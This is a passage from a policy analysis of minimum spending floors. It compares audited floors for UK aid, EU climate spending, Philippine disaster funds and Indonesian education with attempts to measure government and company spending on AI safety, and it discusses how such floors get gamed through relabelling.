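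The fall to 2% among India's most generous firms is less of a worry for a floor on governments, which have little AI safety spending to cut, than for a floor on companies. OpenAI, for example, once pledged a share of its compute for safety that was four times the minimum that the AI Futures Project would start with. A company that had kept such a pledge could drop to the legal minimum and still report full compliance.

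## Audits of governments bound by spending floors

Auditors have examined how several governments met their spending floors, though nobody can check a whole government as closely as China's tax office checks a firm. The floors include those for foreign aid in Britain, climate action in the European Union, disaster preparation in the Philippines and education in Indonesia.

### Hitting 0.7% exactly

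In 2010 Britain's coalition government promised to spend 0.7% of gross national income (GNI, which is GDP adjusted for income flowing to and from other countries) on foreign aid from 2013, the share the United Nations had long urged rich countries to spend. Britain reached the target on time, and Parliament made it law in 2015. Only one other donor had put the target into law, according to *Management of the 0.7% ODA spending target*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI).

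British aid spending did increase. It was about 0.56% of GNI in 2012, so reaching 0.7% required a rise of roughly a quarter in a single year. Aid came to £12.1 billion in 2015 and £14.1 billion in 2017.

The difficulty was hitting the target so precisely. ICAI found that the government treated 0.7% as a ceiling as well as a floor, and nobody knows a year's final GNI until after the year has ended. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2015), the Department for International Development, which ran most of the aid programme, had to forecast the economy, track other departments' aid spending and adjust its own budget to fit. It also had to meet a calendar-year target with accounts that ran to March. At the 2015 level of spending, a 1% revision to GNI moved the target by about £120 million.

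In November and December of the first year, the department spent at least £1 billion more than expected, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *National Audit Office report questions UK aid spending*. The auditors thought the need to hit the target might have made the spending less effective. That is a reasonable worry about any project officials approve in a hurry, but it doesn't show that they wasted a particular sum.

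Officials also had an easier way to adjust the total. *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017), the National Audit Office's follow-up, found that promissory notes made up 19.8% of British aid in 2015, or about £2.4 billion. A promissory note is a written promise to pay an organisation such as the World Bank when it asks for the money. The donor counts the whole sum as aid when it hands over the note, although the organisation may draw on it over several years. Donors have good reasons to pay this way, but a note signed in December also helps a government meet its spending target long before the money is spent.

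The definition of aid is detailed and international, so Britain couldn't simply write its own. But the definition lets a donor count what it spends on refugees in its own country during their first year there. In 2022, when many Ukrainians arrived and asylum claims were rising, Britain counted about £3.7 billion of these costs, more than a quarter of its aid. The refugees needed the help, but much of the money went to British hotels. Because the government was also holding total aid near a fixed share of income, this spending largely displaced aid spending abroad, although the Treasury added some money to soften the effect. A stricter audit would not have disallowed any of these costs, because they were within the rules.

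Civil Society's *NAO criticises government's lack of transparency over aid spending* (2019) reports that the National Audit Office praised the government for meeting its aid spending target every year since 2013 but found that it had put too little emphasis on showing that the aid worked. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of incentives would predict something close to this, since the law rewarded spending and nobody faced a comparable test on results.

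### Aid in a bad year

For most of the 2010s, British governments cut many departments' budgets to reduce the deficit, but they raised aid to 0.7% of GNI and kept it there. Aid wins few votes, so it seems unlikely that it would have done so well without the 0.7% target. The law itself deserves less credit, because Britain had already met the target for two years when Parliament passed it.

When the British economy shrank in 2020 during the pandemic, aid fell 5%, from about £15.2 billion to £14.5 billion, but stayed at the floor of 0.7% of GNI. In 2021, as the economy recovered, the government lowered the share to 0.5% and aid fell another 21%, to £11.4 billion. So the floor limited the fall in 2020, but the comparison is imperfect because the government had much more debt by 2021 and might have cut aid more sharply that year under any rule.

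*FCDO and Treasury urged to start planning for increased aid spending* (Dunton, 2022) describes the cut as deeply unpopular. The government had presented it as temporary, and the National Audit Office urged officials to prepare for the budget to rise again, but it did not return to 0.7%. Doughty (2025), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain had provisionally missed the target again in 2024, and said that the 2015 act allows departures from it, including for economic reasons. The act requires ministers who miss the target to explain why to Parliament, but imposes no other penalty.

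In February 2025 the UK government announced that it would cut aid further, to 0.3% of GNI by 2027, to pay for higher defence spending. The legal floor for aid carried only a weak penalty. NATO's defence spending guideline carries no legal penalty, but the threat from Russia and pressure from Washington gave the government stronger reasons to meet it.

### The EU's climate share

The European Union committed to spending at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. In 2021 the European Commission, which runs the budget, reported spending €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) concluded that the Commission had overstated this figure by at least €72 billion. The auditors estimated the spending at about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget.

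The two figures differ because the auditors and the Commission weighted some spending differently. The Commission gave each type of spending a weight, or coefficient, of 100%, 40% or 0%, according to how much it expected the spending to help the climate. A €10 million project with a weight of 40% counted as €4 million of climate spending. The auditors kept this method but changed weights that they thought the evidence didn't support. The next table shows the largest changes, in billions of euros.

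| Type of spending | Counted by the Commission | Disallowed by the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Income support for farmers, outside the "greening" scheme | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Payments to farms in areas with natural constraints, such as mountains | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Environmental and climate schemes on farms | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Village renewal and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
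| Railways, under the Connecting Europe Facility | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| Electricity connections, under the same fund | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The most inventive accounting was for farmers' income support. Farmers who receive it must follow basic rules on matters such as soil cover and erosion, and can lose part of the payment if they don't. The Commission treated 20% of the money as depending on these rules and gave that part a weight of 40%, so it counted 8% of the total as climate spending. That came to €17.5 billion of roughly €219 billion in payments, although farmers already had to follow the rules. The auditors found that actual penalties were well below 20% and that farmers who broke the rules often got only a warning.

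They also looked at 17 village renewal projects, of which ten were for local roads and two had a link to climate action. One of the 78 local development projects in one sample had such a link, as did one of the 18 in another.

Railways are harder to judge, because trains emit less than lorries but building a line causes emissions that may take decades to offset. The Commission gave similar rail projects a weight of 100% in one fund and 40% in others, and the auditors applied 40% throughout. They call their figures indicative, and someone who rates the climate benefits of rail more highly could defend a total above 13%.

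The Commission also recalculated the climate contribution of the Connecting Europe Facility's projects using the weights for the next budget period, which raised it from €11 billion to €21 billion. The Commission may have believed that the new weights were better, but without the extra €10 billion the reported total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2% of the budget, and the EU would have missed its target. In another fund, the Commission counted as climate spending €1.5 billion that member states had paid themselves.

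The auditors were generous in accepting €28 billion of "greening" payments as climate spending. The scheme rewards farmers for environmentally friendly practices, and the auditors accepted it because climate was among its stated aims. But studies found that it changed how farmers worked on only 2–5% of farmland, since most already met its requirements. Without greening, the climate share would be about 11%. Farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. Some modelling suggests they would be 2.5–4.2% lower without any direct payments to farmers, although farms outside the EU would then produce more and offset part of the reduction.

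The audit doesn't show whether the floor raised climate spending, because it sorts the budget by purpose without estimating what the EU would have spent without the floor. Some of the remaining €144 billion would surely have gone to railways and power lines anyway. Much of the reported total was also money the EU had planned or committed but not yet paid out.

The same auditors had warned in 2016 that the EU was at serious risk of missing its target, and had recommended a system for monitoring what the money achieved. The Commission rejected that recommendation because of the extra work for member states. EU governments adopted formal conclusions on the 2022 audit, recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 9/2022 by the European Court of Auditors* (2022). By then the EU had raised its target to 30% for 2021–2027, and the auditors expected most of the old problems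 to continue.

### Disaster money that stays in the bank

The Philippines has the closest analogue to a spending floor for societal resilience. Under a 2010 law, every province, city and town must set aside at least 5% of its estimated regular revenue for disaster risk. Of this, 30% goes to a quick response fund for emergencies and 70% to prevention and preparation. Local governments report their use of the money on a standard form from the national Commission on Audit, and anyone can read reports such as the City of Naga's *Local Disaster Risk Reduction and Management Fund Utilization* (2025).

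A separate fund with its own plan makes relabelling much harder than the EU's climate share does, though some cities have tried it. Auditors found that Talisay, near Cebu, had charged 20.94 million pesos (about $375,000) to its disaster fund for a traffic command centre that wasn't in its disaster plan, according to SunStar's *Talisay charged non-disaster expenses to disaster fund*. But auditors more often complain that the money sits unspent.

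Piquero (2024), in *COA flags Cebu City of unutilized P1.4B disaster fund*, reports that Cebu City failed to use 1.456 billion pesos (about $25 million) budgeted for construction and equipment in 2022 and 2023. Many of the projects were still waiting for approval or a contractor, and the auditors warned that the delay left the city vulnerable. Kabankalan City had 132 million pesos unspent at the end of 2023, according to Brigada News' *COA reports Kabankalan City's P132M unspent disaster fund in 2023*. The City of Cagayan de Oro's *Local Disaster Risk Reduction and Management Fund Utilization* lists one account with 10.3 million pesos spent by the end of 2024 and 201.4 million left.

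Small towns have the same trouble with much smaller sums. Manila Bulletin's *COA reminds LGUs to utilize fully their Disaster Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that Leon, in Iloilo province, spent 35% of its disaster fund of 10.3 million pesos (under $200,000) in 2023. Pinamungahan didn't carry out 29 of the 54 prevention projects planned for 2024, according to Palaubsanon's *P12.58M unimplemented disaster projects flagged* (2025). The fund is also a share of revenue regardless of danger, so a poor town on an exposed coast gets less than a rich one inland.

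Some unspent money is a good sign, since a town should have most of its quick response fund left after a year without a typhoon. But that can't explain the unspent money in Cebu City and Pinamungahan, which was meant for construction and disaster preparation. These are also cases that reached the newspapers, so they don't show how many of the country's hundreds of local governments spend their funds well.

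A local government moves disaster money it hasn't spent by the end of the year into a trust fund and may use it for disaster work for another five years. In its form for 2024, the Province of Bataan (2025) listed 91 million pesos carried over from 2019–2023, equal to 58% of what it set aside for 2024. The trust fund gives the money some protection, because a council can't divert it in a tight year. After five years, though, whatever is left returns to the general budget for other social services, so a council that would rather build something else can wait until then.

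Philippine councils complied by setting new money aside and then doing little with it, a possibility the ministry model leaves out. Shortages of engineers and slow procurement seem to explain most of this without assuming dishonesty. A floor for AI resilience could have the same result in a hospital trust or a small country that has to secure its computer systems but can't hire the people to do it.

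### Are school lunches education?

Indonesia's constitution reserves at least 20% of the state budget for education, but what counts as education has been in dispute for years. The education law excluded teachers' salaries from the 20% until the Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that they counted, which made the floor much easier to reach.

The latest dispute concerns the free school meals that President Prabowo Subianto introduced in 2025, which aim to feed 83 million schoolchildren and expectant mothers. The 2026 budget earmarked 769 trillion rupiah for education, including 223 trillion for the meals, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia court bars use of education budget to fund free meals* (2026). If the 769 trillion was exactly 20% of the budget, the rest of the education allocation came to about 14%.

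Students and educators challenged the government in the Constitutional Court over its use of the education budget to fund meals. The government argued that better nutrition should be part of education, which has some merit, since hungry children learn badly. A history teacher told the judges that the programme had coincided with salary cuts and the end of other teachers' contracts. On 30 July 2026 the court ruled that the government must take the meals out of the education budget by 2028, and recommended doing so in 2027. The court did not object to the meals themselves, which it called a "real solution" to stunted growth in children.

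In Xinhua's *Indonesia's top court rules free meal program to be separated* (2026), Justice Enny Nurbaningsih says the 20% minimum for education is for students, teachers and other staff, infrastructure, curricula, and the evaluation and development of education. The court allowed the free meals to stay in the 2027 education budget only if their funding did not come out of that minimum.

Two weeks later the government presented a draft budget with 820.9 trillion rupiah (about $46 billion) for education. Finance Minister Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa cited the constitutional 20% minimum and said this was 13.9% more than expected spending in 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia earmarks Rp820.9 trillion for education in 2027 budget* (2026). The total included 240 trillion for the meals, according to CNN Indonesia's *Anggaran Pendidikan Rp820 T di RAPBN 2027, Rp240 T untuk MBG* (2026). The remaining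 581 trillion is again about 14% of total spending, which The Jakarta Post's *House passes 2027 state budget bill into law* (2026) gives as 4.1 quadrillion rupiah. This appears not to meet the court's condition for 2027.

Some plaintiffs criticised the court for not ordering immediate changes to the 2026 and 2027 budgets (Uli, 2026, *Court ruling on free meals funding gets cautious welcome*). The government has promised to comply by 2028 (Antara News, 2026, *Government to separate MBG budget from education budget by 2028*). In a later ruling, in September, the court held that the House of Representatives must approve any fundamental change in how much the central government spends on each function (Uli, 2026, *Court decision tightens House oversight on free meals funding*).

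The floor also applies to planned spending, not actual spending. INDEF, a Jakarta economic research institute, calculates that education got only about 16% of actual state spending in 2024, although the budget had allocated 20%. *Anggaran Pendidikan 2027 Rp824 T, Ini 3 Tantangan Efektivitas Belanja* (Malia, 2026) also reports INDEF's finding that the 2025 increase came mostly from the meals. Recent increases in Indonesia's education figure are therefore a poor guide to what schools received. The ministry for primary and secondary schools has a budget ceiling of only 61.1 trillion rupiah for 2027 and asked for another 157 trillion, according to CNN Indonesia's *Kemedikdasmen Dijatah Rp61 Triliun di 2027, Minta Tambah Rp157 Triliun* (2026). That ceiling understates school funding, because much of the education money, including many teachers' pay, goes through regional governments.

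The ruling could still produce more new money than anything else the auditors and judges did in the four cases. If the 2028 budget is about as large as the 2027 budget and the meals no longer count toward the floor, the government will have to find some 240 trillion rupiah (about $13 billion) of other education spending. It may look for other things to count, as its 2027 education budget already includes support for 148 museums and cultural parks.

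### Definitions, auditors and penalties

| Floor | Definition | Outside check | Penalty for missing it | Real spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK aid, 0.7% of GNI | Detailed, and agreed internationally | National Audit Office and ICAI | Ministers explain themselves to Parliament | Rose by about a quarter in 2013, held until 2020, then fell sharply |
| EU climate, 20% of the budget | Weights that the Commission partly chose and could revise later | European Court of Auditors | None | Effect unknown; the auditors accept 13% |
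| Philippine disaster funds, 5% of revenue | Broad purposes, tied to a local plan | Commission on Audit | Auditors can disallow improper payments, which does nothing about idle money | Money set aside, but often unspent |
| Indonesian education, 20% of the budget | One word in the constitution, which the court has interpreted | Constitutional Court | A binding order, with a delay | About 14% of planned spending without the meals |

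All four floors had a competent outside check, and each found something wrong, so an auditor alone evidently isn't enough. The European auditors could publish a more accurate figure but couldn't change the budget. Indonesia's judges could change the budget, but even they let the government finish one budget and write another before their order took full effect.

Britain had the most precise definition of what counted and the least relabelling in the strict sense, yet its aid money shifted towards whatever the definition allowed, including hotels for refugees. The EU had the loosest definition, and the body that reported progress had also set many of the weights. NATO's core guideline is closer to the British case because it has an agreed definition and staff who reject some claims. Its resilience guideline is looser than the EU's climate share, which at least had published weights that an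 auditor could dispute.

Real spending rose most clearly in Britain, where the penalty for missing the target was among the weakest. The target lasted as long as the political parties that mattered wanted it. This agrees with Müllner's reasons for scoring how much NATO governments support their pledge. It also suggests a limit to what a floor can do for a cause like AI safety, which has no large group of voters behind it and would compete with hospitals and pensions in a recession.

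## What is now spent on AI safety and resilience, and whether it can be measured

When Britain set out to raise its aid to 0.7% of national income, officials knew how much it was spending. No government publishes a comparable total for AI safety. The programmes are small and spread across several departments, and many are also meant to help the AI industry grow. How far a country is from a spending floor therefore depends heavily on which programmes are counted.

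### What governments spend

The main civilian body that tests advanced AI systems in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026, Congress set a small spending floor for NIST's AI research ("no less than" $55 million) and a ceiling for expanding that work through CAISI ("up to" $10 million), according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million.

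Much of CAISI's work would not count as safety work. The 2027 request puts faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and market dominance ahead of testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI. Two are about spreading American AI, one is about competition with China, and the other two are secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. If each area got an equal share, a strict auditor might count $4.4 million of the $11 million as safety spending.

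The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. If a floor covered only CAISI, spending would appear to rise by $17 million, while the laboratories around it would lose $115 million. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also pay for some research that would count, but under budget headings that don't list it separately.

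Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. It tests leading models before release and says it also has over £15 million in grant funding. Its Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping AI systems under control, had over £27 million in funding by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £15 million and the £27 million probably overlap, so adding them could count the same grants twice. The £27 million also includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, which Britain could count towards a national floor and OpenAI towards a company floor.

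Programmes for resilience to AI are smaller still. In 2024 Britain announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from harms such as deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. In March 2025 it announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on preventing misuse and keeping critical systems running. The government also promised that the fund would increase public confidence, AI adoption and economic growth, so the fund's stated purposes are as mixed as CAISI's.

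The next table compares these sums with each country's GDP and public spending on AI research. It uses an American GDP of about $32 trillion, a British GDP of about £3 trillion, and American federal spending on civilian AI research of about $3 billion a year, the approximate level in the mid-2020s. For Britain, it uses the £1.6 billion that the main research funder, UKRI, has committed directly to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, there is "significant additional AI investment" in the rest of UKRI's budget, so the British percentages in the last column are too high. A floor of 0.01% of GDP would be 100 per million of GDP.

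| Programme | Sum | Per million of GDP | Relative to a year's public AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | $0.34 | 0.4% |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | $0.88 | 0.9% |
| NIST's AI research, 2026 minimum | $55 million | $1.72 | 1.8% |
| UK Challenge Fund, if spent in one year | £5 million | £1.70 | 1.3% |
| UK Alignment Project, if spent in one year | £27 million | £9 | 7% |
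| UK taskforce's 2023 money, if spent every year | £100 million | £33 | 25% |

The distance to a floor is easier to measure for the United States, which has annual figures. A floor of 0.01% of GDP would require about $3.2 billion a year, which is 290 times CAISI's budget and 1.7 times what Congress gave the whole of NIST for 2026, including construction money. A 0.1% floor would require $32 billion, and a 1% floor $320 billion, or 29,000 times CAISI's budget. Britain is closer to the 0.01% floor, but even if its institute spent the original £100 million every year and all three grant schemes paid out in a single year, the total would be about £140 million, a little under half of what that floor would require.

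### Eight items and two definitions

These distances are based on governments counting only programmes with AI safety or security in their title or remit. Suppose there are two definitions. The strict one accepts an item only if its main purpose is to reduce serious harm from AI and the payer has little other reason to fund it. The loose one accepts anything that could reduce such harm or help a society withstand it. The two definitions would classify eight plausible items as follows.

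| Item | Strict | Loose | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out how a model reaches its answers | Yes | Yes | The findings can also help engineers build better models |
| Training models to follow instructions | No | Yes | It reduces some harm, but customers pay for it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Yes | Yes | Some are now a legal or commercial necessity |
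| Model security: protecting a model from theft | In part | Yes | A company has its own reasons to guard a valuable asset |
| General cyber defence | No | Yes | It predates AI, though AI makes attacks easier |
| Pandemic stockpiles | No | Yes | They help whether or not AI had any part in the outbreak |
| Media literacy | No | Yes | Schools taught it before deepfakes existed |
| Grid repair | No | Yes | Storms are the usual reason for it |

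Two items and part of a third count under the strict definition, and all eight count under the loose one. A government could use the loose definition in good faith, since a well-defended power grid would limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, and a government that cared only about protection might rationally spend more on grids than on interpretability. But the loose definition also counts large budgets that governments already have. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, had about $2.9 billion a year before the Trump administration began proposing cuts. The national medical stockpile gets about $1 billion a year, and a 2021 law provided $10.5 billion over five years for strengthening the grid. Together these come to about $6 billion a year, or 0.019% of GDP, so the United States would meet a 0.01% floor almost twice over without any new spending. CAISI's budget is about a third of 1% of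 that floor.

Spending on AI safety research can be smaller than the discrepancies between budget figures. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports a proposed cut of around $707 million to CISA, but MeriTalk found that the budget's appendix showed a cut of about $360 million. The unexplained difference is about 12 times the $28 million that the administration wants for CAISI.

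Whether work counts as safety spending can also change over time. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred, and presented it partly as safety research. Five years later the technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. A strict auditor would have accepted the work in 2017 but should probably reject most of it now, because AI companies do it to make products they can sell. A law that listed eligible activities would therefore need regular revision, and companies would know before the regulator which activities had become profitable.

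A cap on capability research needs the same boundary. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little, and ignore activities that use little computing power. Under a safety floor, the same preference would leave doubtful items out of the safety total. Ignoring low-compute activities would suit a floor less well, since much useful safety work needs people more than chips.

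### What company accounts reveal

Companies spend far more on AI safety than governments do, though the evidence for any exact figure is thin. The best evidence is the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October, a document American law requires before a share sale. Gan used it to work out where the company's compute goes. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026.

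The remaining 73% or more covers research, model development, the company's internal use and free use of Claude, and the accounts don't divide it further. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Investors have little reason to object, because they want to know whether the chips earn money, and a chip costs the same whether it runs a safety experiment or trains the next model.

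The safety share comes from a different document, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The September document set out three things companies could report, including how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Gan points out that this figure is based on best-effort labels for one week in July.

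Combining the two documents gives a rough estimate. If all of the 73% were research, it would have cost $4.1 billion in the second quarter, and 6% of that is about $240 million, or close to $1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 73% served free users, but even half the annual figure would be more than 40 times CAISI's annual budget. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, also reports the company's caveat that safety research needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute can't be read as its share of effort. The caveat is reasonable, though a company with a low share has an interest in making it.

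Whether a company meets a minimum also depends on which total is used. The AI Futures Project's proposed safety minimum would start at about 5% of all of a company's compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, and equals about 4.4% of its total compute if research takes 73%. Anthropic would then narrowly miss the minimum, or narrowly meet it if a few more projects counted as safety.

Less information is available for other companies. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The drop may be real, since OpenAI's customers multiplied, but the two figures come from separate analyses, and neither measures safety spending. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitor their models and submit to independent audits,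 but it doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The quantity of compute is verifiable because chips are expensive physical objects and an auditor can check the bills, but the purpose of a computation is much harder to establish. Larsen and Dean think that strong auditing could hold the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. Such an audit could enforce a 25% floor reasonably well, but it couldn't tell whether a company had met a 5% floor or spent nothing on safety.

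Outside reviewers can get closer to an accurate measure, but they may not be able to publish their evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company blacked out most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A regulator that enforced a floor would face the same conflict between disclosure and confidentiality, because the records that prove a project is safety research also describe how a company builds its models.

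### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known voluntary floor in the field lasted less than a year. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members across other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, reporting that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Safety research continued elsewhere in the company, and some of it might have counted toward the pledge under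 a generous reading.

OpenAI never said publicly how much compute it had in July 2023, so outsiders couldn't calculate the 20% it had pledged to safety. "Over four years" could mean using that amount every year, or spreading it across the period and leaving most of it until the end. The total was also fixed at its 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the company could keep the pledge while the safety share fell to 10% of its compute in 2024 and 1.25% by 2027. NATO's guideline avoids this problem because the amount it calls for grows with each member's GDP.

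No outsider checked the pledge either. The public learned about the shortfall because people who were meant to get the compute left the company and talked about it. If a government department ran short of safety money, journalists could at least read its published budget. OpenAI had a strong reason to keep its word, because the pledge had helped it recruit researchers. But those researchers were competing for chips with colleagues whose work would bring in customers, and they had no way to enforce the pledge.

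### Counting tests and papers instead of money

If the purpose of spending is hard to audit, a regulator might instead measure the results of safety research, most obviously through scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues asked whether progress on these tests reflected anything more than progress in general ability.

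Researchers gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. They combined each model's results into a single score, weighting the tests so that the score accounted for as much of the difference between models as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark. Many of the safety rankings were nearly the same as the capability ranking. For example, the models that did well on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods were mostly the more capable ones.

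The result depended heavily on the choice of measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and it tracked capability very closely. A measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy did not. More capable models did worse on a test that penalizes hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, because they knew more.

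Suppose a company's safety score rises from 60 to 75 over a year in which it trained a model with ten times as much compute. If the larger model would have scored 75 without any safety research, the company's reported safety spending did not raise the score. This is the additionality problem applied to results. The company could also comply easily by choosing a benchmark that its next model is bound to do well on. Ren and colleagues recommended limiting the term "safety research" to goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

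That would be too narrow as a definition of what matters. A model that tells fewer falsehoods because it knows more is still safer to rely on, and some important safety work may also improve capability. But the recommendation is easier to defend for a spending floor than for science. Companies will pursue the safety improvements that come with capability whether or not a law requires them to, so the compulsory money can go to other safety work.

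Counting publications avoids some of these problems but has its own. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that only about 2% of AI research articles concerned safety, although their number had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate, from titles, how likely each of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 posts by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind was to be about safety. The safety share of Anthropic's output appeared to be falling. Finke warned against making much of this, because the company publishes some of its work elsewhere and the method counts a short policy post the same as a year's work by 20 people.

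The percentages from these sources measure different things. The 2% is a share of articles worldwide, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of one company's research compute in one week. A law requiring "5% of AI research" would need to specify what the 5% is a share of.

### Whether the field could use the money

The largest companies do not lack money for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Anthropic could afford to double its safety research, but it would have to take the chips from other work, since, as Gan notes, the company says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded what it has. A government grant would therefore do little to increase safety research at such a company, though a rule about chips might do a lot.

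Safety researchers outside the companies have long depended on a few funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest for years. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months. That is nearly four times CAISI's current annual budget and about 1% of what a 0.01% floor would require from the United States each year.

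The supply of people is the obvious constraint. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety worldwide, and another 500 on policy and related work. If the United States had to spend $3.2 billion a year on technical research, that would be more than $5 million for each of the 600 technical workers worldwide. At $500,000 per researcher, including equipment and overheads, the money would pay for 6,400 people. If the field grew by 25% a year, it would take more than ten years to reach that size. For Britain, 0.01% of GDP is £300 million, enough to employ 1,000 people at £300,000 each, which is more than the whole technical field in 2025.

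A sudden floor at this level would therefore raise salaries or draw in people whose work only slightly resembles safety research. Some of the newcomers would be excellent, because machine learning has a large pool of researchers working on neighbouring problems and most fields attract talent with higher pay. But researchers need time to learn which problems matter, and officials need even longer to learn which researchers are good. Governments have experience with programmes of roughly the size of the £27 million Alignment Project, which would have to be about 11 times as large, every year, to meet Britain's 0.01% floor.

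The money could be spent much faster on compute. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend $3.2 billion on compute in about seven and a half weeks. Academics and government institutes could use far more compute than they have, particularly for studying large models. But they would be bidding against companies that already find chips scarce, so in the short run part of the money would go into higher prices.

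AI systems may also ease the shortage of researchers. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate is uncertain because versions of Claude did the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of research compute in the July week, twice as much as safety did. If AI agents can do good safety research, a government could buy more of it by buying computing time, without waiting ten years for new researchers to train. A 2025 estimate of the field's capacity could then be far too low. The main difficulty would be checking the work, which still takes experienced people, and agents that write thousands of plausible safety papers would make a quota easier to fill.

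For societal resilience, the agencies, suppliers and trained staff mostly exist already, but their funding is unsteady. CISA could rehire people and restore programmes within a year or two, and utilities have lists of transformers to replace. But CISA ran on a series of temporary funding measures from October 2025 into the following spring, without a full-year budget, which makes it hard to sign long contracts. A guaranteed minimum would help with that, as it would help arms manufacturers that want to know whether orders will last. It would also invite gaming. If Congress cut CISA by $707 million one year and restored the money the next as "AI resilience", the government could report $707 million of new spending even though the agency's budget had only returned to its earlier level.

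## Rules that could make a floor harder to game

The country in the ministry model has a GDP of €2,000 billion and already spent €0.3 billion on AI safety, so it had to find another €1.7 billion to meet a floor of 0.1% of GDP. Where relabelling was easy, only €0.1 billion of that was new money. The next table shows the model's results under rules meant to prevent relabelling, in billions of euros. The sums are illustrative and assume that missing the floor would be worse for the government than complying.

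| Rule | Old or planned money counted | New money | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.6 | 0.1 | Count whatever sounds relevant |
| Closed list and outside checker | 0.4 | 1.3 | Rewrite projects to fit the list |
| Maintenance of effort | 0.5 | 1.2 | Count growth that was coming anyway |
| Common international fund | 0 | 1.7 | Win the money back in contracts |
| Capability targets | 0.8 | 0.9 | Prepare only for the test |
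| Compute floor, results secret | 0.8 | 0.9 | Call capability research safety |
| Compute floor, results published | 0.3 | 1.4 | Run pointless experiments |

### A closed list and an outside checker

A closed list names everything that counts towards the floor and excludes everything else. With a competent checker, it might raise k, the difficulty of relabelling, from 0.5 to 2, which would cut the relabelled sum from €1.6 billion to €0.4 billion.

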